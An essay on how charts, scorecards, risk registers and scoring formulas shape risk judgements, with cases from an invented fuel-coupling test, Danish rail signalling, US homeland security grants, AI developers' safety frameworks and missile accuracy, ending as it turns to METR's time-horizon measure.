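# How charts, scorecards and numbers make risk judgements in technical evaluation reports

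## What it means for a chart or a score to make a risk judgement

A technical evaluation report describes how engineers, scientists or officials tested something, what they found, and how dangerous they consider it. The subject may be a rocket booster, a nuclear power station, a piece of software or an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The writers usually use tables, scores and charts to get from the test results to a short verdict, such as "acceptable", "high risk" or a coloured cell in a summary table. People who never saw the tests then use that verdict to decide whether to launch, license, patch or hold back what was tested.

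Researchers in the sociology of quantification, science and technology studies and critical security studies hold that a representation such as a chart or table helps to make something count as a risk of a given size, as well as describing it. This constitutive claim differs from the ordinary view that charts and tables only show a danger the tests uncovered. "A chart makes a risk judgement" is shorthand for saying that people who use the chart reach a judgement they would not have reached, or not in that form, without it.

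In 2008, Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens complained that their fellow sociologists had left the study of numbers largely to accountants, anthropologists and historians. Berman and Hirschman (2018) judged in *The Sociology of Quantification* that this had clearly changed.

### A leaking coupling

In an invented example, a company makes a coupling, the joint that connects a fuel hose to a tank. For a report, its engineers test 80 couplings, 20 each in cold, heat, vibration and salt water. Three leak in the cold test, one badly and two slightly, and none leak in the other tests. All three leaking couplings come from a single production batch, which supplied five of the 20 in the cold test.

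| Step | What the engineers do | What they keep | What they drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the hazard | They test closed couplings for leaks | Fuel escaping from a closed joint | The fitters' complaint that the joint is hard to close with gloves on |
| Score the test | They count a leak as a failure only above a set flow | One failure in 20, or 5% | The two slight leaks and the shared batch |
| Combine the scores | They pool the four tests | One failure in 80, or 1.25% | The fact that the failure happened in the cold |
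| Draw the chart | They set a bar for 1.25% beside a bar for the old model's 5% | The improvement | How uncertain both figures are |
| Apply the threshold | They compare 1.25% with the company's limit of 2% | "Acceptable", in green | How near the limit the result lies |
| Write the summary | They give the managers one sentence | "Leakage risk is low" | The figure, the limit and the tests |

Each of these choices can be defended. A slight leak may do no harm, and pooling gives a larger sample. But if the engineers had counted every leak, the pooled rate would have been three in 80, or 3.75%, which is over the limit. If they had kept their strict definition of a failure but reported the cold test on its own, the rate would have been 5%, also over the limit. In the suspect batch, three of the five couplings leaked. One failure in 20 is also weak evidence of the true rate, since the usual 95%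 confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the result) runs from about 0.1% to 25%. These versions differ only in how the engineers summarise the results for the same couplings, and one of them leads the managers to ship the couplings to filling stations in the far north.

A reader who has the engineers' raw table can undo the pooling in a minute, but a reader who has only the summary cannot. Even a published figure can be hard to take apart. In *Numbering*, their introduction to a collection of studies on numbers in social life, Day, Lury and Wakeford describe a project by the researcher Dawn Nafus. Working with a designer, she wanted shoppers to scan the barcodes of what they bought and so build a personal version of the national consumer price index. Recording the prices was easy, but she could find no direct way to relate one household's purchases to the aggregations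 inside the national figure, and she concluded that the index was too hard to untangle.

Percentages add another difficulty. In the same collection, Jane Guyer points out that anyone with a basic education understands a percentage, which is why it moves so easily from one setting to another, often without its denominator. It then becomes a share of what she calls a "vague whole". The 1.25% in the coupling report is a share of a specific set of couplings, a quarter of which sat in a freezer, a quarter in an oven, a quarter on a shaking table and a quarter in brine. No filling station operates under that mixture of conditions, but a manager who reads "1.25%" will take it as the share of couplings that leak in general.

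### How things become marks on paper

The most influential account of this kind of conversion is *Laboratory Life* (1979), by Bruno Latour and the sociologist Steve Woolgar. It draws on the nearly two years Latour spent in the mid-1970s observing Roger Guillemin's biology laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. Latour and Woolgar were struck by how much the scientists wrote, and spoke of a "strange mania for inscription". The web essay *writing and laboratories* describes a large notebook on every bench, technicians who filled blank sheets with figures when they were not handling instruments, labels on the test tubes, and identifying numbers pencilled on the rats' fur.

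They used "inscription" to cover "all traces, spots, points, histograms, recorded numbers, spectra, peaks, and so on", as quoted in *Visualizing the Composition* (Zhu, 2022), a review of Latour's work on images. *Laboratory Life* defines an inscription device as a piece of apparatus, or an arrangement of several, that turns a material substance into a figure or diagram which people in the office can use directly. Latour later broadened this to any set-up, whatever its size or cost, that provides a visual display for a scientific text. In the coupling tests, the flow meter, its operator and the rule about what counts as a failure together make an inscription device. The freezer on its own is not one, because it only makes things cold.

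For risk reports, the term "inscription device" has to be extended once more to cover opinions, because much of what goes into these reports starts as opinion. For example, a panel of experts may give each danger a mark out of ten. The panel, the form and the person who averages the marks turn opinions into a number, much as the meter and its operator turn a leak into one. An inscription device here is therefore any arrangement of instruments, people and procedures that turns a material event or an opinion into an inscription.

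Latour describes what happens next as a chain. Scientists go from a rat to a chart and then to a simpler chart, altering what they pass on at each link. Zhu stresses that, for Latour, no single image is convincing by itself. A diagram deserves belief because somebody could trace it back, link by link, to the animal or the sample. If a link breaks, the truth of the earlier stages no longer reaches the later ones. This gives a usable standard for a risk report. "Leakage risk is low" is only as credible as the path from it back to 80 couplings, and if a report prints the sentence without the path, managers have to trust it on some other basis.

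Whether people in fact believe a figure is a separate question, which Latour took up in a later essay, *Visualisation and Cognition* (1986). He wanted to explain the power of modern science without supposing that a new kind of mind appeared in the sixteenth century or that scientists have larger brains. He looked for the cause in the ordinary handling of paper. In one of his examples, the French navigator La Pérouse landed on Sakhalin in 1787 and wanted to know whether it was an island. A local man drew him a map in the sand. The man knew the coast and could draw it again, but La Pérouse needed the map in a notebook so that he could take it back to Versailles.

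Latour's explanation of persuasion rests on properties that the notebook map has and the coast lacks. The map is flat, so nothing on it is hidden and a person can see at a glance what would take weeks to see by ship. It can be carried from Sakhalin to Versailles without its lines changing. Because it is flat and keeps its scale, a geographer can also combine it with other maps into a chart of the whole Pacific. Latour calls such things "immutable mobiles". In a dispute, a person who has many of them, well aligned, can present them all at once. A doubter must then produce as many or give in, and producing them takes money, instruments and time. A fitter who thinks the couplings are dangerous in winter faces this problem when an engineer presents a bar chart, because the fitter's evidence is a memory of cold hands and a smell of fuel.

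This explains a good deal, though it rests on case histories and does not measure how much more an audience believes a chart than a spoken report. Hoeppe (2019), in *Medium, calculation, play*, a study of digital images in science, objects that the notion does not distinguish a hand-drawn map from a machine-generated graph. This matters for modern reports because software may redraw a chart whenever the data change, so at best only the printed copy is "unchanging". The same properties also help critics, because a table that reaches the company's managers intact will also reach a regulator intact, and the regulator can add up the columns again and find the other two leaks.

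### Why officials reach for numbers

Latour's account concerns people who want to convince others. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter asked why administrators take up calculation. He thought outside pressure explained more than the common answer, which is that everyone else copied the success of numbers in physics. When legislators, courts or rivals suspect officials of favouritism, those officials cannot just say "in our experience this is safe", as trusted officials can. They need a procedure that appears to leave no room for favours, such as calculation by fixed rules.

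Porter's chief American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which had to defend its dams and flood works before Congress against railways, power companies and competing agencies. As opposition grew, the Corps made its cost-benefit analysis more uniform and explicit. French state engineers, who belonged to an elite body with secure standing, also made calculations but kept more room for discretion. If Porter is right, the scores that fill a risk report may reflect outsiders' distrust of its writers as much as the exactness of the writers' knowledge.

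The rule still depends on a judgement, however. In the coupling report, somebody decided how fast fuel must escape before a leak counts, and that choice settled the verdict. An engineer can hide the choice by citing only the 1.25% result and the 2% limit. Fixed rules at the end of the procedure tend to move discretion towards the beginning, where fewer outsiders look. Rules still have the advantage that an outsider can find the flow limit in the report and challenge it, which nobody can do with "in our experience".

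To apply a single limit, the engineers needed a single number, so they had to treat a failure in the freezer and a failure in the brine as the same kind of event. Sociologists call this commensuration, which means putting different things on a common scale so that they can be compared or added. Espeland and Stevens, who did most to establish the idea, treat commensuration as a form of power as well as a tool of thought. Whoever sets the scale decides which differences are kept as differences of amount and which are dropped. Refusing to commensurate, as when people say that a life has no price, is therefore also a move in a dispute. The company could have refused in a small way by reporting four separate rates. A common scale is at least natural for leaks. To add crushed fingers to leaking fuel, the engineers would have needed a rate of exchange between the two. Risk matrices, the coloured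 grids that rank dangers by likelihood and severity, supply such a rate without stating it.

Commensuration can also produce things that did not exist before. *After Numbers?*, Lippert and Verran's introduction to another collection of number studies, describes office staff whom Ingmar Lippert observed working out a company's carbon footprint. The staff lacked a figure, so they produced one with a division and a multiplication and continued their work, although the formula did not make mathematical sense. Lippert and Verran attribute this to the standing of numbers, which people can use to cover a gap, rather than to stupidity or fraud. They argue that once everyone agrees to act as if two things connect, the two do connect in practice. Another study in the collection, by Daniel Neyland, follows an algorithm that was supposed to delete surveillance footage automatically. It did not quite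 do so, but its makers took it to market anyway.

### Equipment that shapes the work

Security scholars have brought these ideas closest to judgements of danger. Amicelle, Aradau and Jeandesboz (2015) introduced a special issue of the journal *Security Dialogue* on what they call security devices. Much of the earlier writing dealt with "technologies of security", a phrase that calls to mind body scanners and biometric gates. Amicelle and his co-editors wanted to include walls and paper files as well, and the call for contributions published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) also lists electronic records, maps and databases. All of these devices make a security practice possible and hold it steady for a time.

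A scorecard, the table that gives each category of risk its level or colour, can change what people do. Once an organisation has one, somebody must run the tests and fill in the cells at every review, and next year's reviewers will want the same rows so that they can compare. Latour used an example in several articles, retold by Zhu, that shows how an object can have this effect. A hotel manager wants guests to hand in their keys when they go out. He asks them and then puts up a notice, but many still forget. When he fixes a heavy metal weight to each key, most guests hand it in because nobody wants to carry it about. Similarly, an empty cell in a required table gets a number from people who would not have responded to a polite request for their views.

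The editors of the special issue describe such effects as performativity. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some utterances perform an action, as when saying "I promise" makes a promise. Helen Verran has proposed, as Day and colleagues report, that numbers can also work as speech acts, which set up relations and prompt people to act. In the context of risk, performativity means that a model, score or framework changes the practice it describes. The best-known case comes from finance. Donald MacKenzie argued in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) that when option traders in Chicago began to use prices calculated from the Black–Scholes formula, they helped to bring market prices closer to the formula. After the crash of 1987, prices moved away from it again. Using a model can therefore make it more or less accurate, and evidence is needed to tell which has happened.

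How much a score changes what it measures depends on what is being measured. Carolin Gerlitz and Celia Lury studied Klout, a service that scored social media users' influence from one to a hundred, based on their last 90 days online. Users watched one another's scores and tried to raise their own. Companies bought the scores and offered prizes to people with high ones, perhaps a new phone to try or a free weekend in some city. Being measured changed how users behaved, an effect sociologists call reactivity. A rubber seal doesn't react to being measured, but the people who design seals do, and they may well work towards the flow rate at which a leak starts to count.

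### Three strengths of the constitutive claim

It is easy to slide between versions of the claim that differ greatly in what they commit one to. They need separate names.

The attention claim is that the way results are represented affects what people notice. A single bar for four pooled tests gives a reader no reason to think about winter, but four separate bars would if the one for the cold test were taller than the rest. Few people would deny this, and experimenters can test it by showing the same data in two forms to two groups. The claim is compatible with the ordinary view, because a careful reader might still notice the omission, ask for the cold test result and reach the right verdict.

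The category claim goes further, holding that the representation fixes the category on which action depends. Institutions act on "acceptable" and "not acceptable" rather than on the full detail of a coupling, and in the company's procedure the score determines which category a coupling belongs to. A careful reader makes less difference here, because the shipment goes out when the cell is green, even if someone in the dispatch office has doubts.

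To show that a representation produced a risk judgement, one needs a case in which the evidence stays the same and the representation varies. An example in *Science, technology, security* (Evans, Leese and Rychnovská, 2020), an article on how researchers might work with security agencies, does not meet this test. Czech websites with conspiracy stories and pro-Russian propaganda had drawn little notice before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Experts and politicians then began to see them as an extended arm of the Russian government, and the national security strategy of 2015 listed disinformation as a security issue. The new category changed the terms in which officials argued about false news. But the threat may also have grown after the annexation, or the Czechs may have had better reason to believe in it, in which case the new label followed the danger at least in part.

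The strongest version is the ontological claim that there is no risk apart from its representations. Few authors say this outright. Lippert and Verran come close when they describe numbered things as "ontologically multiple", meaning that different practices produce different versions of a thing, which people then have to hold together as one. They cite Tjitske Holtrop's study of the figure 6.15%, which stood for girls' enrolment in school in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and mattered a great deal to the Dutch officials engaged there. Holtrop found that the figure referred to several things as it passed between the schools, the spreadsheet and the levels of administration, and that it was treated as certain at some times and doubtful at others. This is still a thesis about numbers and what they count. The claim that nothing lay behind the 6.15% goes further, because whether the girls were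 in school did not depend on the figure.

A better argument for the ontological claim starts from what a probability is. Any one coupling will either leak this winter or not. To give it a risk of 1.25%, 5% or 60%, one must first place it in a class, such as all the couplings tested, those tested in the cold, or those from the bad batch. Nothing about the coupling determines which class is right, so the size of the risk, unlike the leak itself, does seem to depend on somebody's choice. The realist answers that once the class is chosen, how often its members leak is a matter of fact, which the engineers can get wrong. Choosing a class selects one of many such facts without creating any of them. In practice, some classes also suit the purpose better than others, and the pooled class is a poor one for a filling station in the far north.

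### The joint does not read the chart

Realists object that if representations created risks, a company could fix a leak by improving a diagram. Whether a joint holds depends on physical facts, such as whether its seal stiffens in the cold, and colouring its cell green on a chart does not change them.

The objection also raises a problem for people who criticise charts. Calling the coupling report misleading implies that the danger was greater than the managers took it to be, so the danger must have had a size independent of the report. Anyone who holds that there is no risk apart from its representation cannot consistently call a representation misleading, because there would be nothing for it to misrepresent. This ontological claim seems to merge what the critic is judging with the only standard for judging it.

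Latour denied that his work had ever threatened the reality of things. When a fellow scholar asked him whether he believed in reality, he answered, in *Do You Believe in Reality*, that science studies had added reality to science by showing researchers among their instruments and materials. Zhu likewise reads Latour's "construction" as compatible with realism, meaning only that people have to reach facts through step-by-step work.

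The more modest reply is more useful. The constitutive claim, in its attention and category versions, is about judgements and the actions tied to them, not the physical behaviour of the joint. A score has no effect on how a seal behaves at −20 °C, but people who read a summary decide whether the company sends 10,000 couplings to places that cold, so the score can affect how many leak. The realist can accept all of this without giving up realism, which suggests that much of the disagreement was with the ontological claim alone.

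No case history will settle that claim, because a believer and a realist could still disagree about whether any record of the actual leaks was another inscription or another fact. Case histories can help test the category claim. Spaceflight, finance, software security and AI evaluation all have written procedures that tie an action to a level or a colour, and some have left enough of a record to show how the same evidence would have looked under another defensible rule. The claim has support where the other rule would have changed the level and the level decided the action. It fails where the people in charge had already decided and picked the score to match. These cases can look alike from outside, so it matters who knew the result, when they knew it, and whether the rule was already in force.

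## Choosing which dangers are counted

In the coupling example, the fitters complained that the joint was hard to close with gloves on, but the engineers left the complaint out before they ran any tests. Later steps cannot correct the omission because they have no figure to compare with the limit. A manager who reads the finished report cannot tell whether the engineers examined the danger and found it small or never examined it.

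In *The Social Construction of Risk Objects* (1992), the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner argued that people who call something a risk identify an object that poses the danger, a harm, and a causal link between the two. Each part takes work to establish and can be disputed. Someone has to define the object as a separate thing before anyone can blame it, and then persuade others that it causes the harm. Hilgartner called an object established in this way a risk object. It can lose that status, for instance when its defenders discredit the causal link or blame something else.

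The object a report names as the source of danger affects who is expected to act, as road deaths show. Suppose a driver brakes late, hits a pole and dies because the rigid steering column crushes his chest. The late braking and the column both helped to cause the death. For decades, American safety campaigns focused on drivers. In the 1960s Ralph Nader and other critics pointed to the car, whose makers could have fitted a collapsible column, and in 1966 Congress passed a law that led to federal safety standards for vehicles. A report that lists only drivers' mistakes can be accurate in every figure and still identify nothing for carmakers to fix. Similarly, the coupling company has to redesign a joint if it names the coupling as the source of the leak, but it can order a training course if it names the fitter.

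### What a railway kept off its register

Large projects usually keep their risk objects in a register, which typically gives each one a likelihood, a cost and a person responsible. The Signalling Programme of Rail Net Denmark, the body in charge of the country's rail infrastructure, is a well-studied example of how people decide what may go into a register.

*Risk Management in large Danish public capital investment programmes* (Themsen, 2014) describes how the Danish government, to prevent cost overruns, required all large public transport projects to adopt comprehensive risk management. The Signalling Programme was the first project under this rule. The government did not specify how a project should manage its risks. It had drawn on research by Bent Flyvbjerg and others, who found that nine in ten very large projects across 70 years had overrun their budgets, by roughly 20 to 45%. Themsen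 points out that this research compared budgets with final costs and did not examine what risk management does inside a project.

The parties wanted different things from it. The Ministry of Transport wanted better oversight because the national auditors had criticised its monitoring. The Ministry of Finance wanted the programme finished on time and within budget. The project managers wanted a tool to help them think, so they did not much mind if the risk values rose. A rise bothered the Ministry of Finance and the auditors, who took it to mean that the programme's goals had become less certain. A manager who enters a doubtful item may therefore improve his own planning but alarm the people who pay for the programme.

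Themsen and Skærbæk (2018), in *The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies*, found that the programme they studied accepted some uncertainties as risks and excluded others after disagreement. They call the accepted ones "pure risks" and the excluded ones "impure risks". These labels refer only to whether an item was accepted, not to how likely or serious it was. They explain the sorting partly by the visual power of inscriptions. Items listed in a register or chart look like the project's risks, while worries that do not fit the format do not. They also explain it partly by the role of the risk consultants, whose standing as experts helped them settle what counted as a proper risk.

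People on the programme had thought the excluded items relevant, and according to Themsen these items remained part of the daily work even though the formal process left them out. New uncertainties also arose during the work, and some of these could not be included either. Themsen and Skærbæk argue that this created a false sense of security about the project's objectives. When people doubted the system's output, staff revised the tools, the terminology and people's roles. These revisions protected the framework, because critics could blame a faulty tool rather than the idea of comprehensive risk management.

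That last finding is the most worrying, since it describes a system that can absorb evidence against itself. This doesn't mean the programme should have accepted every impure risk. Colleagues can sincerely believe in a danger that is trivial or imaginary, and consultants who turn such items away are doing their job. The problem is that a minister who sees only the pure risks does not know there was a disagreement, and so cannot ask who won it or why.

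### A list built into a detector

Equipment can fix a list of dangers more firmly than a written register can, because nobody can add another danger by hand. Klimburg-Witjes, Poechhacker and Bowker observe in *Sensing in/security* that sensors detect only what their designers built them to measure, which in security work means whatever the designers took to indicate a threat. On this view, a sensor is an inscription device used outside the laboratory.

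In *When Risks Meet* (2020), Teresa Degenhardt and Mike Bourne follow the development of a border detection device to study how designers arrive at such a list. They describe the risk built into the device as the product of practical experience, professional expertise and science coming together. The experience of threat came from people who work in security, and scientists had to turn it into something they could test in a laboratory before they could use it. For example, an officer may distrust a van because of how the driver answers a question, but a chemist needs a named substance, a concentration and a time within which the alarm must sound. The device includes only the parts of the officer's experience that can be specified in this way, and the rest is left to the officer's judgement.

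Bourne had already worked with Heather Johnson and Debbie Lisle on Handhold, an EU-funded project to build a portable detector for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. In *Laboratizing the Border* (2015) they showed that developers also relied on assumptions about users and competitors they had to imagine. Travellers are an obvious group to ask about in any such project, because they would have their own views on what is threatening about a border check.

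A detector's alarm for caesium should mean that caesium is present, so the alarm isn't arbitrary even though someone chose which materials the detector checks for. The risk judgement is more likely to go wrong when the detector stays silent. Silence means that it detected nothing on its list, but a tired officer may take it to mean that the van is safe.

### New York's missing monuments

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security cut New York City's main counterterrorism grant by 40%, from $207.56 million to $124.45 million. The grant came from the Urban Areas Security Initiative, which funds cities at high risk of attack. According to CBS News' *N.Y., D.C. Boil Over Security Cuts*, a government worksheet obtained by the Associated Press listed four major financial assets in the city and no national monuments or icons. Mayor Michael Bloomberg replied that captured terrorists carry maps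 of New York and not of the other 45 places on the list.

*How the Department of Homeland Security has explained its funding cuts*, from the Office of Congresswoman Carolyn B. Maloney, a New York representative and so a party to the dispute, collects officials' statements to the press, including their explanations for the count of zero icons in New York City. Michael Chertoff, the secretary of homeland security, said that an "icon" was generally a monument in which nobody lived or worked. Office buildings counted for more, so classing landmarks that way helped New York. His assistant secretary, Tracy Henke, said that the Empire State Building and the Brooklyn Bridge were listed under tall buildings and bridges. The Statue of Liberty was left out of the city's score, partly because it is federal property, but was included in the state's.

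If Chertoff was right, counting zero monuments in New York raised the city's score for some of its landmarks. CBS News nevertheless reported that the lack of monuments had led to the cut. The fuller account in *Homeland Security Grants* (2007), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that this was unlikely to be the main reason.

The department defined risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, and estimated it in two ways. For asset risk, it sorted more than 200,000 sites into 38 types, such as dams, chemical plants and bridges, and paired each type with 14 kinds of attack. Experts gave each pair a vulnerability score of 1, 2 or 3. They scored types, so a famous bridge and an obscure one came out alike. For geographic risk, the department counted things in and around each city, including intelligence reports,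 investigations, suspicious incidents, residents, military sites and large gatherings. Its measure of a city's vulnerability used the number of international visitors and the miles of road designated for nuclear waste shipments. It then combined the two estimates:

Total risk = (0.5 × asset risk) + (1.0 × geographic risk)

Monuments are assets, so they belonged to the half of the calculation with the lower weight. Two less visible choices probably hurt New York more. First, the department drew a ten-mile buffer around each city or cluster of cities for 2006, whereas in 2005 it had counted only what lay inside city limits. Suburbs and nuclear plants outside the old boundaries now added to many cities' scores. Officials concluded that this had lowered the relative risk of New York and Washington, though they could not separate its effect from those of the other changes. They also found that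 the buffers had assigned some sites to more than one city. Second, the department left economic loss out of geographic risk because it had no suitable measure for cities, which is unlikely to have helped New York, the country's financial capital.

Risk was only part of the decision. Panels of police officers, firefighters and other professionals scored each city's spending plans for likely effectiveness, and the department gave this score a weight of one third. Maloney's office reported that New York ranked in the top quarter for risk and the bottom quarter for its application. Congress had also cut the programme from $830 million to about $711 million. If New York had kept its 25% share, it would have received about $178 million. The cut by Congress therefore accounts for roughly $30 million of the city's $83 million loss, and the fall in its share to 17.5% accounts for about $53 million.

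Chertoff also disputed that there had been a cut. He said the 2005 grant had made up for a very low one the year before, and that the new sum was in line with the average. New York had received an average of about $135 million a year over the previous three years, so the new sum was in line with it, but only because the average included the $47 million of 2004.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Department of Homeland Security Preparedness Grants* (2007) records a June 2006 hearing at which members and witnesses argued largely about what should count. Bloomberg listed 18 planned, attempted or successful attacks on New York since 1990. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's senior Democrat, thought that terrorists who choose symbolic targets would choose Las Vegas, and that San Diego's nearness to the Mexican border should have put it among the 35 cities that qualified on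 risk. Henke and Chertoff had told reporters that protecting farms in the Midwest protected the New Yorkers who ate the food. Each of these arguments would move money if the department wrote it into the formula. The dispute remains political even in technical language, because cities will ask for variables that favour them whether their claims are good or weak.

The department changed the formula for 2007. Officials told GAO they had taken in comments from many parties and wanted a method that was easier to understand.

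| | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Over 200,000, in 38 generic types | About 2,100 nationally critical sites, in two tiers |
| Threat to a city | Counts of reports, investigations, visitors and ships | Intelligence analysts' judgement, in four tiers |
| Vulnerability | Estimated separately for asset types and cities | Treated as equal for most of the country |
| Economic loss | Absent from geographic risk | Part of the score |
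| Total | Asset and geographic risk, weighted and added | Up to 20 points for threat and 80 for vulnerability and consequences |

Several of these changes address New York's complaints, especially the economic measure and the use of judgement in place of raw counts. Some may have happened anyway, since the department revised the method every year. In 2008 it changed the boundaries again, to match the metropolitan areas that federal statisticians use. GAO then judged the method generally reasonable but found that limits in the vulnerability element reduced its value. That element was the same for almost every city, so it could do little to change their order.

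The 2006 grants also allow a rough test of the category claim, that a representation fixes the category on which an institution acts. GAO varied the weights on asset and geographic risk and found that some cities could move across the line for eligibility. The evidence about those cities stayed the same, so their status depended on the weights. But Chertoff chose where to draw the line, and the department let in 11 cities below it, including San Diego and Las Vegas, because they had received money the year before. A city just under the line that had received nothing in 2005 might have been able to apply under different weights.

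### What AI developers track

Developers of the most capable AI models publish frameworks that list the dangers they will test for and how they will respond to the results. A danger listed as a tracked category gets tests, staff and a place in the system card, the report that comes with a new model.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. The last covered a model's ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, rated persuasion medium and the other three categories low. The overall rating was the highest of the four, so GPT-4o was rated medium overall.

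In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The revised framework tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would track a capability if the danger was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

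A reasonable argument for this is that the success of a propaganda campaign depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and whether anyone notices, and testing the model before release reveals little about any of those. But the decision also depends heavily on how severity is defined. A rigged election may kill nobody and have no agreed price, so it ranks low on a scale of deaths and dollars however serious people think it is. In Hilgartner's terms, OpenAI also moved the risk from one object to another. Under the old framework, the source of danger was the persuasive model, and a high enough rating could hold back its release. The source is now mainly the customer who misuses the model, and the company looks for that customer after release.

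Without the persuasion row, GPT-4o's overall rating would have been low. OpenAI's rules permitted release at either level, so the row changed the rating but not whether the model could be released. The row would have mattered more for a later model with a high persuasion score.

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework to cover models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The two companies had access to much the same published research on persuasion, but their lists differed because they disagreed about which dangers such a framework should handle.

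### How long the list should be

A short list of dangers is more practical to assess, because each extra row needs a test, people to run it and more of the reader's attention. It is also easier for an outsider to see how each row affects the result. Homeland security officials said one benefit of the 2007 formula was that, with fewer variables, they could trace how a change in one assumption changed a particular city's ranking. In 2006 they had used about 60 variables and could not tell how adding asset types had affected the ranking.

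The department also had a list with no effective limit, the National Asset Database. It had asked the states to name their critical sites, under criteria so loose that by 2006 the database held 77,069 entries, including a petting zoo. Newspapers mocked the list, and some critics thought the department had based its grants on it, though officials told GAO that they had not.

The main argument for a long list is that leaving a danger out affects everyone who later relies on the list, and the omission can go unnoticed. New York's score of zero provoked an argument, whereas the omission of economic loss made no headlines. Requiring a danger to be measurable before listing it can also be circular, because organisations build tests for the dangers they track. OpenAI, for example, had tests for persuasion partly because persuasion was on its list. The dangers that people find hardest to fit into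 a format may include the newest ones, as the Danish programme found when new uncertainties arose during the work.

The arguments for a short list are mostly about scoring, while those for a long one are mostly about keeping a record of dangers, so an organisation can meet much of both by keeping two lists. It scores a few dangers and publishes the others, giving the reason for leaving each one out, the name of whoever objected and a review date. OpenAI's 2025 framework does part of this with a second tier of research categories, for dangers that OpenAI takes seriously but that do not meet the criteria for tracking. The coupling company could do it in one line under its table: "Difficulty of closing the joint with gloves on: reported by fitters, not tested."

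## Turning tests into numbers

Once a danger is on the list, somebody has to test for it and express the result as a number. The coupling engineers reported one failure in 20 for the cold test. They made three choices to reach that figure, besides setting the flow at which a leak counts. First, they counted all 20 trials, which was easy because nothing went wrong with the test itself. If two more couplings had cracked while a technician clamped them into the freezer, the engineers could have excluded them as handling accidents, or counted them because fitters handle couplings too, and reported three failures in 22, or 14%. Second, they left each coupling lying still and didn't tug on the hose to see whether it would leak. Finally, they assumed that a dry freezer was enough like a filling station in January.

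An entire dispute can be about what counts as a success, as it was over the Patriot missile's record in the 1991 Gulf War. How hard the tester tried gets less attention, but it matters a great deal when poor performance would be reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from computer security in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one test, the AI model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

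A success therefore shows that a model can do something, while a failure may only show that the tester gave up early. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. Tests cannot prove such a limit, but failure by ten skilled teams over a month is still better evidence of one than failure by one team in an afternoon. A report can at least state how long its testers tried and what tools they had.

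### Missiles that never flew the real route

No amount of effort removes the fourth choice, about the freezer and the filling station. The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that nobody can get from a test to a claim about use without a similarity judgement, which is a judgement that the two are alike in the ways that matter. The test result can't supply this judgement, because any two situations are alike in some respects and different in others. A freezer at −20 °C resembles a northern forecourt in temperature but not in wind, ice or tired hands. Pinch observed that investigators use the same reasoning in reverse after accidents, when they test parts to work out what must have happened.

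Some similarity judgements are better than others. The coupling company could check its own by trying a few couplings at a real filling station, but nobody could run the equivalent check on nuclear missiles.

Engineers describe a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, or CEP. A 1980 article in The New York Review of Books defined it as the radius of a circle, centred on the target, within which half of all warheads should land. The official CEP was 200 yards for the American Minuteman III and 1,400 yards for the older Titan II. Planners used the CEP, the warhead's power and the target's strength to calculate the chance of destroying an enemy missile silo. This was 11% with one Titan II shot and 21% with two, compared with 91% for two Minuteman III shots.

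The United States tested these missiles by firing them west from California to Kwajalein, a lagoon in the Marshall Islands. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Richard Garwin, a physicist and former presidential adviser, told the magazine that engineers adjusted the guidance after each test until the warheads landed where they should. When they changed the missile or the range, a new error appeared that nobody had calculated in advance. He expected another such error on the northern route, where gravity, winds and air density are different, and there would be no practice shots to correct it.

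Garwin was describing bias, the distance between the target and the centre of the scatter. If warheads scatter around the target in a round, bell-shaped pattern with a CEP of 200 yards, half land within 200 yards of it. If the whole pattern shifts 200 yards to one side, only about 31% do. Bias also makes a second shot less useful. The official figures for Titan II fit the usual rule for independent shots, by which two chances of 11% combine to 21%, but two warheads that miss because of the same unmodelled wind are not independent.

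The Air Force disagreed. Colonel Alan MacLaren told the magazine that gravity and atmosphere were "unimportant if we have done our homework right". But James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, had told the Senate in secret testimony in 1974 that flights from the western test range were not very helpful in determining accuracy against the Soviet Union, and that nobody could know what accuracy a real attack would achieve.

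Donald MacKenzie's history of this dispute, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), traces how a fact such as a CEP depends on test ranges, instruments, models and people whom others believe. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes his central question, whether some sphere of the technical is "genuinely insulated from politics and the clash of organizational interests". In this case, doubts about missile accuracy helped supporters of the bomber, which competed with missiles for the Air Force's money, and later helped critics of the nuclear build-up. The Air Force benefited from confidence in missile accuracy because its strategy of attacking Soviet silos needed accurate missiles.

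A conclusion can be true even when the people who reach it stand to gain from it, and specialists came to regard the worry about gravity over the Pole as largely answered. Only a war could have tested the remaining judgement, that the test flights were similar enough to a wartime attack.

The choice of trials mattered here too. According to the same article, a general admitted at a Pentagon meeting in 1967 that about 40% of the new Minuteman II missiles were out of action because their guidance systems had failed. These failures did not affect the official CEP of 600 yards, because a missile that is never launched has no landing point to measure. If the CEP was right, half of the working missiles, or about 30 of every 100 new missiles, would have landed within 600 yards of their targets.

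### One curve, several headlines

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known figures in AI evaluation, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR has documented the calculation in unusual detail, so readers can follow each choice.

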